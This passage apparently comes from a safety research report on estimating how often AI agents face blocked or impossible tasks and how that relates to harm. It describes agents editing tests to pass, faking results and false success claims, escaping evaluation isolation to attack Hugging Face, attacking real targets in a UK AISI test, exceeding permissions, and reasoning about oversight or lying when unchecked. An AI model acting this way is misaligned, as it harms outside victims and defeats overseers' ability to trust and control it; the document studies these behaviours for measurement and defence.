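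The unknown share of impossible tasks also affects estimates of how capable agents are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that agents are far less capable in real work than on benchmarks. One forecast based on benchmarks has agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, while Naam's estimate is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Critics objected that some of the researchers' tasks may be impossible. If 10% are, an agent must complete 89% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, no agent can reach 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a lot or very little of the gap, and OpenAI's completion rates do not show how many there are.

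### Pushback, failure and infeasibility

User pushback, agent failure and task infeasibility can each occur without the other two.

Users often push back when nothing has failed, for example because they have changed their minds. When an agent does fail, the user may fix the code or close the session without pushing back. If a task is infeasible and the agent explains why, the user may accept the explanation and not push back.

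In a hypothetical log of 1,000 tasks, ten are blocked. In six of these, the agent asks for the missing credential and the user provides it. In the other four, the agent fakes a result, and the user notices and complains in only one. Users also complain about 400 of the 990 tasks that aren't blocked. Estimating the blocked share from complaints gives 40.1%, and estimating it from requests for access gives 0.6%, while the true share is 1%. Reading all 401 complaints would reveal only one of the ten blocked tasks.

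A safer agent would change these counts even if users kept assigning the same tasks. If it asked for the credential all ten times, requests for access would rise from 0.6% to 1% and the faked results would disappear. The log would then seem to contain more blocked tasks, although only the agent's behavior had changed.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A direct count would avoid these problems, but logs are too large for people to read in full, so a language model would have to do most of the labelling. Its mistakes can greatly distort the count when blocked and impossible tasks are rare.

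Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of blocked tasks that it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of other tasks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

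true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of tasks as blocked and has a sensitivity of 80%. The true share then depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | True blocked share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 6.3% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 0% |

At 97% specificity, the corrected share of blocked tasks is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. At 95%, it is 0.01/0.75, or 1.3%. Lowering specificity by two percentage points cuts the estimate to about a third because the false alarms come from the large majority of tasks that are not blocked. In 1,000 tasks with a true share of 1.3%, the judge correctly flags about 11 blocked tasks and wrongly flags about 49 others. A specificity below 94% would make the corrected share negative, so the assumed accuracy can't be right for this log unless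 sampling error explains the negative value.

Small validation samples give imprecise estimates of specificity. If people check 100 tasks that are not blocked and the judge is right about 97 of them, the 95% interval for its specificity is roughly 91.5% to 99%. With 6% of tasks flagged, the true share of blocked tasks could be anywhere from zero to 6.3%. People would need to check around 1,100 such unblocked tasks to narrow the specificity interval to about one percentage point either way.

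The judge that Baumann and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts when it only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. This accuracy is tolerable for such a common event. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 79%, the measured pushback share of 45.7% would correspond to a true share of 42.6%. A judge with the same accuracy would be useless for blocked tasks, because it would flag 21% of tasks even if none were blocked.

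Checking a random sample of the flagged tasks by hand is more efficient. It gives the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and leads to a simpler formula:

true share = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

In the example with 6% flagged, precision would be 52% at a specificity of 97% and 18% at a specificity of 95%. Reading 100 flagged transcripts would easily distinguish these two cases. Tang and colleagues checked precision this way and got 93%, but only after their second pass had discarded almost half of the original episodes. Estimating sensitivity still takes a lot of work, because it requires searching the unflagged tasks for the few that the judge missed.

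Both formulas assume that the judge is as accurate on the log as it was on the checked sample, which can easily be false. ImpossibleBench's judges, for example, did much worse on complex coding tasks than on short ones, catching as little as 42% of the cheating. If the sensitivity in the example were 42% instead of 80%, and the specificity stayed at 97%, the corrected share would rise from 3.9% to 7.7%.

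### The range for each kind of task

No log study has directly measured the share of requests that are underspecified, blocked, broken or impossible. The available counts allow only the following ranges:

| Kind of task | Nearest count | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Questions about vague requests, plus complaints caused by them | About 1–4.5% of messages; vague requests that caused no question or complaint come on top |
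| Blocked | Requests for missing credentials or access | 0.4–2.0% of turns; about 0.5–7.5% after allowing for blocked tasks that the agent did not recognise |
| Broken | Complaints caused by inconsistent instructions | 0.11% of complaints; no figure for faulty tests or environments |
| Impossible | Two-to-four-hour research tasks not completed unaided | Anywhere from 0 to about 54% |

The range for underspecified tasks is the sum of Anthropic's rate of stops for vague requests (0.4–2.1% of turns) and the rate of complaints in the study by Tang and colleagues (0.6–2.3% of messages). The two should overlap little, because an agent that asks about a vague request is less likely to guess wrong. But the studies cover different users, and the sum is a rough minimum. Estimating an upper limit would require someone to read a sample of requests and decide which missing details mattered.

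The range for blocked tasks is too wide to choose between the fictitious models A and B, because it includes their break-even share of just under 1%. It also measures the share of turns rather than tasks. If a typical task takes several turns and is blocked at most once, the share of tasks blocked will be higher than the share of turns blocked.

The figure for broken tasks comes from Tang and colleagues, who at first labelled inconsistent instructions separately. They merged this label with the one for underspecified instructions because it applied to only 0.11% of episodes, or about 18 episodes in 20,574 sessions. Users therefore seem to complain about contradictions rarely. The count doesn't measure how often contradictions occur, because a developer may not notice that the instructions were inconsistent, and an agent may follow the wrong instruction without mentioning the conflict.

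The logs give no lower bound above zero and no useful upper bound on how often agents meet impossible tasks. The best estimate is still the 1.5% from the issue trackers of three Python projects, although that figure is a share of issues, not of requests to agents.

A direct measurement would not need a very large sample. If 1% of tasks are blocked, labelling 1,000 independent tasks by hand would give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The labellers would need to know which files, tools and permissions the agent had, because a transcript often doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task another way. Outsiders could try this on SWE-chat, whose logs are public, but its 589 users are early adopters working on open-source code. The companies that run the agents have much broader samples. In a later study of users' expertise, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions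 from about 235,000 people. Its privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the transcripts, so they would have to rely on a judge or ask users for permission.

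## What incident reports can and cannot say about frequency

Incident reports often explain why an agent misbehaved. Some also state whether its task was possible by permitted means, which usage logs rarely show. But people don't usually write an incident report when an agent lacks a password, says so and stops. A collection of reports can therefore show what share of harms came from blocked or impossible tasks, but not how often agents meet such tasks.

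The share of harms that occur on blocked tasks can be very different from the share of tasks that are blocked. The fictitious model A does half of its harm on blocked tasks when only 0.2% of its tasks are blocked. Someone who assumed the two shares were equal would overestimate the share of blocked tasks 250-fold.

### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent did something outside its permitted scope or tried to. Most of the paper concerns a model of repeated attempts, but the audit also records whether each task could have been completed within the permitted scope:

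| Could the agent have completed the task within its scope? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 | 27% |
| Unknown | 9 | 41% |
| Yes | 3 | 14% |
| Labelled "prohibited path" | 2 | 9% |
| Varies, or the question does not apply | 2 | 9% |

The six cases in the first row include both blocked and impossible tasks. In one, required files were missing. In another, the system the agent was supposed to work on had expired after 24 hours.

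Between 6 and 15 of the 22 incidents (27% to 68%) came from tasks that could not be done within the permitted scope. The share is 27% if all nine unknown tasks were feasible and 68% if none was. This range holds only if Bouke's other labels are correct.

Those labels are uncertain. A second person read the same sources without seeing the first reader's answers, and the two agreed on feasibility in only 12 of 22 cases (55%). Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In almost all the disagreements, one reader gave a definite answer and the other answered "unknown", so they differed mainly over whether a report contained enough information to judge feasibility.

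Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment, and Bouke did not class its task as infeasible. Twelve incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. The range of 27% to 68% therefore comes almost entirely from agents under test or in training, and one case is far too few to estimate the share for ordinary users.

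An impossible task does not fully explain an incident either. In one of the six cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It then tried to give up seven more times. A working abort command might have prevented the harm even though the task was impossible.

The reports are more useful for identifying the obstacles agents meet. In OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access. Another had to give a post a specific "updated" time on a website that offered no way to set it. OpenAI had not meant the spreadsheet task to be impossible, and it attributes such faults to unstable infrastructure, misconfigurations and the scale of its training. An analyst could look for the same faults in a usage log and count them there.

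### Deriving a relative risk

A share of harms becomes more informative when the share of tasks is also known. With *w* again as the blocked share, let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the harm rates on blocked and ordinary tasks. Blocked tasks then produce harm in proportion to *wh*₁, and ordinary tasks in proportion to (1 − *w*)*h*₀. Dividing the first by the second gives the harm odds, the number of harms on blocked tasks for each harm on an ordinary task:

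harm odds = *wh*₁ / ((1 − *w*)*h*₀)

The task odds are the number of blocked tasks for each ordinary task:

task odds = *w* / (1 − *w*)

Dividing the harm odds by the task odds cancels out *w* and leaves the relative risk:

relative risk = *h*₁ / *h*₀ = harm odds / task odds

For model A at a blocked share of 0.2%, the harm odds are about 1 and the task odds about 0.002. Dividing the first by the second gives the same relative risk of 500 as before. This calculation uses only the mix of tasks among the harms and the mix among all tasks, so it works without harm rates. It is valid only if investigators are equally likely to discover harm in both classes.

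OpenAI's report supplies both mixes for ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack: the 198 never-solved tasks out of 898, and their 93% share of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Treating a discussed task as a harm, Bouke calculates

relative risk = (0.93 / 0.07) / (198 / 700) = 13.3 / 0.283 ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board.

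### How far to trust the figure of 47

Discussing a task on the board broke the agents' isolation from one another, but it was much less serious than the attack. METR (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and Bouke gives about 700 for the attack. The relative risk for the attack was above 47 if agents with unsolved tasks were more likely than the others to go from discussion to attack, and below 47 if they were less likely.

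The figure also depends on very few solved tasks. Agents can have discussed at most 198 unsolved tasks. Since these were 93% of the tasks they discussed, they discussed at most about 213 in total, including no more than 15 solved tasks. If they discussed 100 tasks, only seven were solved. The relative risk would have been 82 with four solved tasks and 30 with eleven.

"Never solved" is also not the same as impossible. Suppose that half of the 198 tasks were impossible, that the rest were only too hard for the models, and that agents discussed the two halves equally often. The relative risk for impossible tasks compared with all others would then be

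(0.465 / 99) / (0.535 / 799) ≈ 7

If agents had discussed only the impossible half, the figure would be about 107. The 47 is better read as the relative risk for tasks the models could not solve, whatever the reason.

Part of the difference probably comes from running time, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that does not may continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing a participation rate of about zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest. The relative risk of 47 is per task, so it can be combined with a share of tasks. The relative risk per hour of work would probably be lower.

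Finally, the figure comes from a single evaluation, which was reported in detail because its agents misbehaved so badly. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products use. In a later test, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and harness could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The relative risk would stay at 47 only if such measures reduced harm by the same factor on solved and unsolved tasks.

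The result can be very different for another harm. In the *CURA* suite, agents falsely claimed success on 26% of infeasible tasks and about 17% of feasible ones, a relative risk of only 1.5.

### Working backwards to the share of tasks

The formula can also be turned around. If the relative risk is known from elsewhere, dividing the harm odds by it gives the task odds, and from these the blocked share. Bouke's range of 27% to 68% corresponds to harm odds of 6/16 to 15/7, which give these results:

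| Assumed relative risk | Blocked share if 27% of harms come from blocked tasks | Blocked share if 68% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (fictitious model B) | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| 47 (ExploitGym) | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 500 (fictitious model A) | 0.07% | 0.4% |

The results range from 0.07% to almost 10%, so the audit can't narrow the estimates from issue trackers and usage logs. They would also mostly describe test tasks, since most of the incidents happened in tests. And they are calculated as if the 22 incidents, which involved different models, tasks and permissions, came from a single agent with a single relative risk.

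Better reports would help a lot. If a company's own incidents gave the exact harm odds, the method would produce a single figure for that company's blocked share, assuming a relative risk of 47. If that relative risk were off by a factor of two, the share would be off by roughly the same factor.

### When a solvable task looks impossible

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much depends on who classifies the task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other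 five models had none in 44 runs.

In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, incorrectly according to AISI, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the error marked the intended entry point as out of scope. The broken task was therefore impossible under the permissions the agent had been given, but feasible under those AISI had meant to give it.

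Bouke classed the incident as infeasible. Classing it as feasible would lower the audit's range from 27–68% to 23–64%. AISI reports that agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions, so neither label fits every run. A count of runs would have to classify each one separately. The audit counts the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, and the deleted database as one incident each. Counting runs instead would give much more weight to large incidents.

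Calculating a relative risk for the misconfigured prompt also requires the number of misconfigured runs that went well. Suppose that six of the ten harmful runs had the misconfigured prompt. If 61 of all 122 runs had it, the relative risk would be (6/61)/(4/61) = 1.5, so the misconfiguration would have made little difference. If only 20 runs had it, the same ten harmful runs would give a relative risk of (6/20)/(4/102), or about 7.7.

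Even with these numbers, ten harmful runs would be weak evidence, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI has since measured harm rates under more controlled conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios designed to resemble the incident. Models attempted the most serious kind of unsanctioned action in 0% to 60% of runs. These rates have a known denominator, but because every scenario resembled the incident, they give the harm rate within this class of situations, not the share of deployment tasks that fall into it.

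### Choosing a denominator

Anthropic has published the number of transcripts it searched for its own incidents, and the totals are unusually large. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about 21 per million transcripts. A fourth case was in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

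The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower than the first, although both are based on nearly the same incidents. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the agent little opportunity to reach an outside system. The lower rate applies to all of Anthropic's testing and training, and the higher one applies to tests in which the agent may have internet access.

Neither denominator separates feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Bouke classes three of the four incidents as infeasible and the fourth as unknown, so the odds that an incident involved an infeasible task are at least 3 to 1. The risk of harm on an infeasible task would then be at least 57 times the risk on a feasible one if 5% of the tasks in comparable tests were infeasible, and at least 7 times if 30% were. Four incidents are too few for a precise figure, but a random sample of a few hundred transcripts would show which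 share is closer to the truth.

### Which incidents become public

An incident enters Bouke's audit only if someone notices it, investigates it and publishes a report. Bouke required that report to come from a developer, evaluator, government body or regulator, and accepted press coverage only as supporting evidence. Incidents at ordinary companies often go unpublished, since a company whose agent deletes a customer's files has little reason to release a technical account. This may be why the audit contains only one case from deployment, and the low number is not evidence that such cases are rare.

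Some harms are easier to detect than others. AISI's security team noticed its incident because of unusual network traffic, and Scientific American quotes an expert who considers the lack of monitoring "the common failure". At OpenAI, an alert in late June led staff to the message board, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed a breach. Harm to an outside victim is more likely to be discovered than a fake software package in a private project, which may never come to light. Incident reports therefore probably overrepresent intrusions and underrepresent false claims of success.

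Incidents also take time to become public. In a case involving an Australian government statistics portal, 54 days passed before the event was detected, and another 44 before it was disclosed. Bouke's search ended on 26 September 2026, so it will have missed some incidents from that summer.

Missing reports distort a count of incidents more than they distort the share from blocked tasks. If nine in ten incidents stay secret regardless of the type of task, the count is ten times too low but the share is unaffected, apart from chance. The share is wrong only if incidents on blocked tasks are more or less likely to become public than others. The reported harm odds are then

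reported odds = true odds × (chance of publication if blocked / chance of publication if ordinary)

A developer might prefer to publish an incident that it can blame on a faulty test. If this made incidents on blocked tasks twice as likely to become public as other incidents, Bouke's range of 27–68% would correspond to a true range of 16–52%. The opposite bias is also possible, since a developer may not want to admit that it assigned impossible tasks.

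Outside investigators depend on the developer for data even when an incident is famous. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face case. METR reports that OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Their investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first used a message board in May.

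### What incident databases would need to record

Public databases collect reports from many sources, but their entries can leave out details needed to estimate frequency. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has an AI-generated summary that mentions the escape, the cheating and that no customer data was stolen. It doesn't mention that some tasks may have been impossible, or how many tasks the evaluation included. The entry dates from the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, before the technical report came out, so a database would also need to update its entries.

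Bouke proposes a minimum list for incident reports:

- whether the task could have been completed within the permitted scope
- whether the agent had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- what allowed the harmful action to succeed, such as open internet access or an exposed password
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- when the event, its detection and its disclosure took place

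The first item would settle most of the unknown cases and narrow the range of 27% to 68%. But the list doesn't include the number of tasks that went well, so it would improve the estimated share of harms without supplying the denominator needed for a rate. Aviation authorities can turn accident counts into rates because they also know how many flights took off. To do the same for agents, the company that runs them would have to report how many tasks the agents handled over the same period, with the same permissions, and how many of those tasks were blocked.

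The company could estimate the relative risk by classifying only its incidents and a random sample of tasks. Suppose it has 30 incidents among a million tasks, and 12 of the 30 were on blocked tasks. It draws 1,000 tasks at random, without regard to how they ended, and finds that ten were blocked. The relative risk is (12/18)/(10/990), or 66. Scaling up the sample gives about 10,000 blocked tasks in the million, so the harm rate was about 0.12% on blocked tasks and 0.0018% on ordinary ones. Reviewers should classify the incidents and the sample by the same rules, ideally without knowing which is which, because knowing that a task ended in harm could make them more likely to call it blocked.

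## Whether a laboratory rate holds for the same kind of task in deployment

The weighted sum needs an agent's harm rate on blocked or impossible tasks in real use, but laboratories measure its rate in tests. Using the laboratory rate for deployment, which is called transport, is valid only if whatever drives the rate is the same in both settings. If the harm rate differs in deployment, the sum can be wrong even when the share of these tasks is correct.

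GPT-5 had measured harm rates of 54% and 9% on the same impossible coding tasks under different conditions. Suppose a company knows that 1% of its tasks are impossible. If it uses a laboratory harm rate of 54%, it will expect these tasks to add 0.54 percentage points to its overall harm rate. If the agent's harm rate on such tasks in the company's own product is 9%, they will add only 0.09 points, a sixth as much.

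If laboratory rates on blocked tasks don't hold in deployment, a company can choose the wrong model even when the rates are off by the same factor for every model. Suppose the fictitious models A and B each misbehaved a sixth as often on blocked tasks in deployment as in the laboratory, while their rates on ordinary tasks stayed the same. The break-even share of blocked tasks would rise from just under 1% to 5.7%. A company with 3% blocked tasks would choose B based on the laboratory rates, although A would be safer.

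### A way to stop

In the main ImpossibleBench runs, an agent that found a faulty test was supposed to stop and explain, but it had no way to end the run early. Zhong and colleagues also tested a setup in which an agent that found an error in the task could end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the three models' rates, which had been within five points of one another, were no longer close. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

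Interactive products are closer to the ImpossibleBench version with an exit, because the agent can end its turn and tell the user what is wrong. Unattended jobs may be closer to the version without one, especially if the software restarts the agent until the tests pass. Many companies use agents in both ways, so their harm rate is a weighted average of the two. If 80% of impossible tasks go to interactive sessions and 20% to unattended jobs, and the ImpossibleBench rates apply, GPT-5's rate is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 54% = 18%. Unattended jobs would then account for 60% of the harm on impossible tasks.

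An interactive product may still have a higher rate than 9%, because the laboratory instructions specified exactly when to use the exit and a product's instructions may not. In Matter's software set-up tests, a tool for reporting problems had no effect on its own.

Whether the exit would help as much in deployment also depends on why it worked. Bouke points out that we can't tell from the published rates whether agents only stopped sooner or also became less inclined to cheat while they were still working. If they only stopped sooner, much of the benefit would disappear in a product where users often tell the agent to keep trying. Agents can also reverse a decision to stop without such pressure. In a test of search agents that Bouke cites, agents reversed between 20% and 67% of their initially correct refusals after searching further.

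### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when its task looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in six groups of laboratory tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the laboratory runs as tests, depending on the group, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

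The detector relied mainly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its success shows that the transcripts contain clues, but not that the model doing the task noticed them. For a more direct measure, Williams and colleagues had a monitor search the model's reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as how a grader might score the answer. The monitor found such thoughts in 76% of runs on reward-hacking tests, which included impossible coding tasks, and in 0.12% of real traffic. A model can think about oversight without believing that the task is a safety test, and GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking runs.

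Part of the gap between 76% and 0.12% must come from the tasks themselves. The traffic sample excluded OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and few chats resemble an impossible coding task. If the model thought about oversight on 76% of such tasks in real chats and never on anything else, they would have to make up 0.16% of the traffic to produce the 0.12% rate. That share is plausible for a chatbot, so the figures don't prove that the model reasons differently about the same task in real use.

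Coding traffic is a better comparison. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations. On a laboratory task that asked for an impossible software change, the released version of o3 reasoned this way in 58% of runs. If agents did so equally often on real impossible tasks, such tasks would make up fewer than one in 5,000 Codex conversations. Since 1.5% of issues in the three Python trackers were impossible, it seems more likely that agents think about oversight less often when an impossible task is real. The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different models and the monitor probably missed some cases in the traffic.

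If models behave better when they suspect a test, laboratory harm rates are too low for deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence that they do. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in openly available reasoning models. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may act more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested.

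Laboratory rates could also be too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no reason to hold back. When the models studied by Järviniemi and colleagues attacked outsiders, they often justified it by stating that the targets were simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, the researchers summarized Claude Mythos 5's transcript from the July 2026 incident, up to the point just before it submitted malicious code to a real software project. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

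With more evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. For this model, the claim that the target was simulated looks more like an excuse for the attack than a cause of it, so the model's harm rate might not fall much when the targets are real.

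Suspecting an alignment test had the opposite effect and generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models. A laboratory harm rate may therefore be too high for deployment if the model thinks it is in a hacking exercise with no real victims, or too low if it thinks somebody is checking whether it follows the rules.

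Thoughts about oversight can also lead a model either to follow rules or to misbehave. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model reasoned that a monitor would see it running code and decided to obey a rule against doing so. In another, a model concluded that it could lie because nobody could check its answers. In one test, such reasoning became more common as o3's training progressed, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

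How often models recognize that they are being tested also varies between test suites. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested while doing its tasks, although they may sometimes have noticed without writing it down. It would therefore be wrong to apply one correction factor to all laboratory rates.

An analyst can at least compare the harm rate in runs with and without thoughts about oversight. Suppose such thoughts appear in 76% of laboratory runs, and the agent misbehaves in 20% of all runs. If it misbehaves in 15% of runs with these thoughts and 36% of runs without them, the rate in deployment may be closer to 36%. If the rates are instead 25% and 4%, the overall rate is still 20%, but the rate in deployment may be closer to 4%. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups of runs may differ in other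 ways and some models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### The means to do harm

An agent can only misuse a credential that it can reach. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much such opportunities matter. They ran five models in simulated workplaces, on jobs such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software, and varied two conditions independently. One was whether the environment offered an unauthorised action that would work. The other was whether the agent could still see the limits on what it was allowed to do. Each combination had 300 runs, and the table shows the share in which the agent did something unauthorised that took effect:

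| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The design guaranteed the zeros, since an agent can't succeed at an action that isn't available, so they provide no evidence that the agents were unwilling. The 9.3% shows that visible limits didn't always prevent violations, although they made them much rarer. In ten other workplaces, the models broke the limits in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing and in none of 250 runs when they were visible.

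Limits can go missing in deployment when a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can take in and the harness replaces the history with a summary. In four of the ten workplaces, Ying and colleagues compared a summary that kept the limits with one that left them out. Agents violated the limits in 0% of runs with the first summary and 87% with the second. A short laboratory test in which the instructions stay visible could therefore greatly underestimate harm in long tasks. Blocked tasks may be especially vulnerable, because repeated failures fill up the history.

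None of these rates can serve as the harm rate for blocked tasks, because every task had a permitted solution. They show that the same model can have very different harm rates on the same job depending on its permissions and on what the harness keeps in the model's context. Time or performance pressure mattered less, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and an unauthorised action was available.

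ImpossibleBench also shows that cheating on impossible tasks depends on the agents' access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but less well against GPT-5 and o3, which also used other methods, such as writing objects that count as equal to whatever the test expects. A company that protects its test files would therefore need to adjust the laboratory rate separately for each model.

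To separate the agent's behaviour from its surroundings, Bouke writes the chance of harm at each attempt as

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something unauthorised and *b* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Published tests show that *b* can vary a lot. In one that Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, or half as many. In another, a model tried them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only three.

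An analyst could measure *a* in the laboratory and estimate *b* from the permissions in the real product. If the laboratory lets every unauthorised action succeed and the product stops nine out of ten, the chance of harm per attempt is ten times lower in the product. The reduction per task can be much smaller, because agents often retry. If an agent makes ten unauthorised attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The calculation also assumes that *a* stays the same, although an agent may give up or try another method after a refusal.

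### The number of attempts

A test may allow ten attempts where a real job allows hundreds. Bouke's model shows how harm builds up over *K* attempts. For a task that the agent cannot complete, let *e* be the chance of harm at each attempt and *g* the chance of a safe stop. The agent reaches attempt *t* only if neither has happened before, which has probability (1 − *e* − *g*)^(*t* − 1). Multiplying this by *e* and adding up the results for all *K* attempts gives

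harm within *K* attempts = *e* / (*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)^*K*]

If *e* and *g* are both 1%, the harm rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 9% after ten attempts and 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43% after 100. It cannot exceed 50%, because harm and a safe stop are equally likely to come first. For a product that allows 100 attempts, using the 9% rate would underestimate harm almost fivefold, and multiplying that rate by ten would overestimate it about twofold.

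The chance of a safe stop hardly affects a short test but matters a great deal in a long one. With *e* fixed at 1%, the formula gives these harm rates:

| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17% | 17% |

Two agents that look equally safe after ten attempts can therefore differ greatly in safety after 100. A company can also use the formula to set a limit on attempts. If *e* and *g* are both 1% and the company tolerates harm on at most 5% of its impossible tasks, it should allow no more than five attempts at each.

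These calculations assume that *e* and *g* stay constant, which the ImpossibleBench results contradict. Allowing ten submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It would have risen to 98% if every submission had carried the same risk as the first and agents never stopped. Some combinations of model and task probably lead to cheating immediately and others hardly ever, which makes the average misleading. If so, extrapolating from an average first attempt would greatly overestimate the harm in longer runs.

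Counting harms and stops at each attempt would avoid this problem, but few tests publish enough data. Bouke examined 102 evaluations and found that 79 didn't separate agents that ran out of attempts from those that failed in other ways. Ninety didn't say whether agents knew how many attempts they had. An agent that knows it is on its last attempt may behave differently, so even a detailed record from a ten-attempt test might not predict what happens in a longer one. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of running time.

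### Different obstacles

When a test has an inverted expected value, the agent can see which output will pass and write incorrect code to produce it. When a credential is missing, the agent has no such output to match, so it has to find another credential, invent the data it was supposed to fetch, or build a substitute for the service. An agent might readily do one of these things and never do another, so a harm rate for contradictory tests may not apply to missing credentials.

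Rates vary widely even among similar obstacles. Ying and colleagues tested ten additional workplaces under the same conditions. The share of runs with a violation was lowest, at 20%, when the task was granting staff access to systems, and highest, at 100%, when it was undoing a faulty software release. Each figure comes from 25 runs, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's rate of cheating on contradictory tests also varied widely, from 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks to 76% of SWE-bench tasks.

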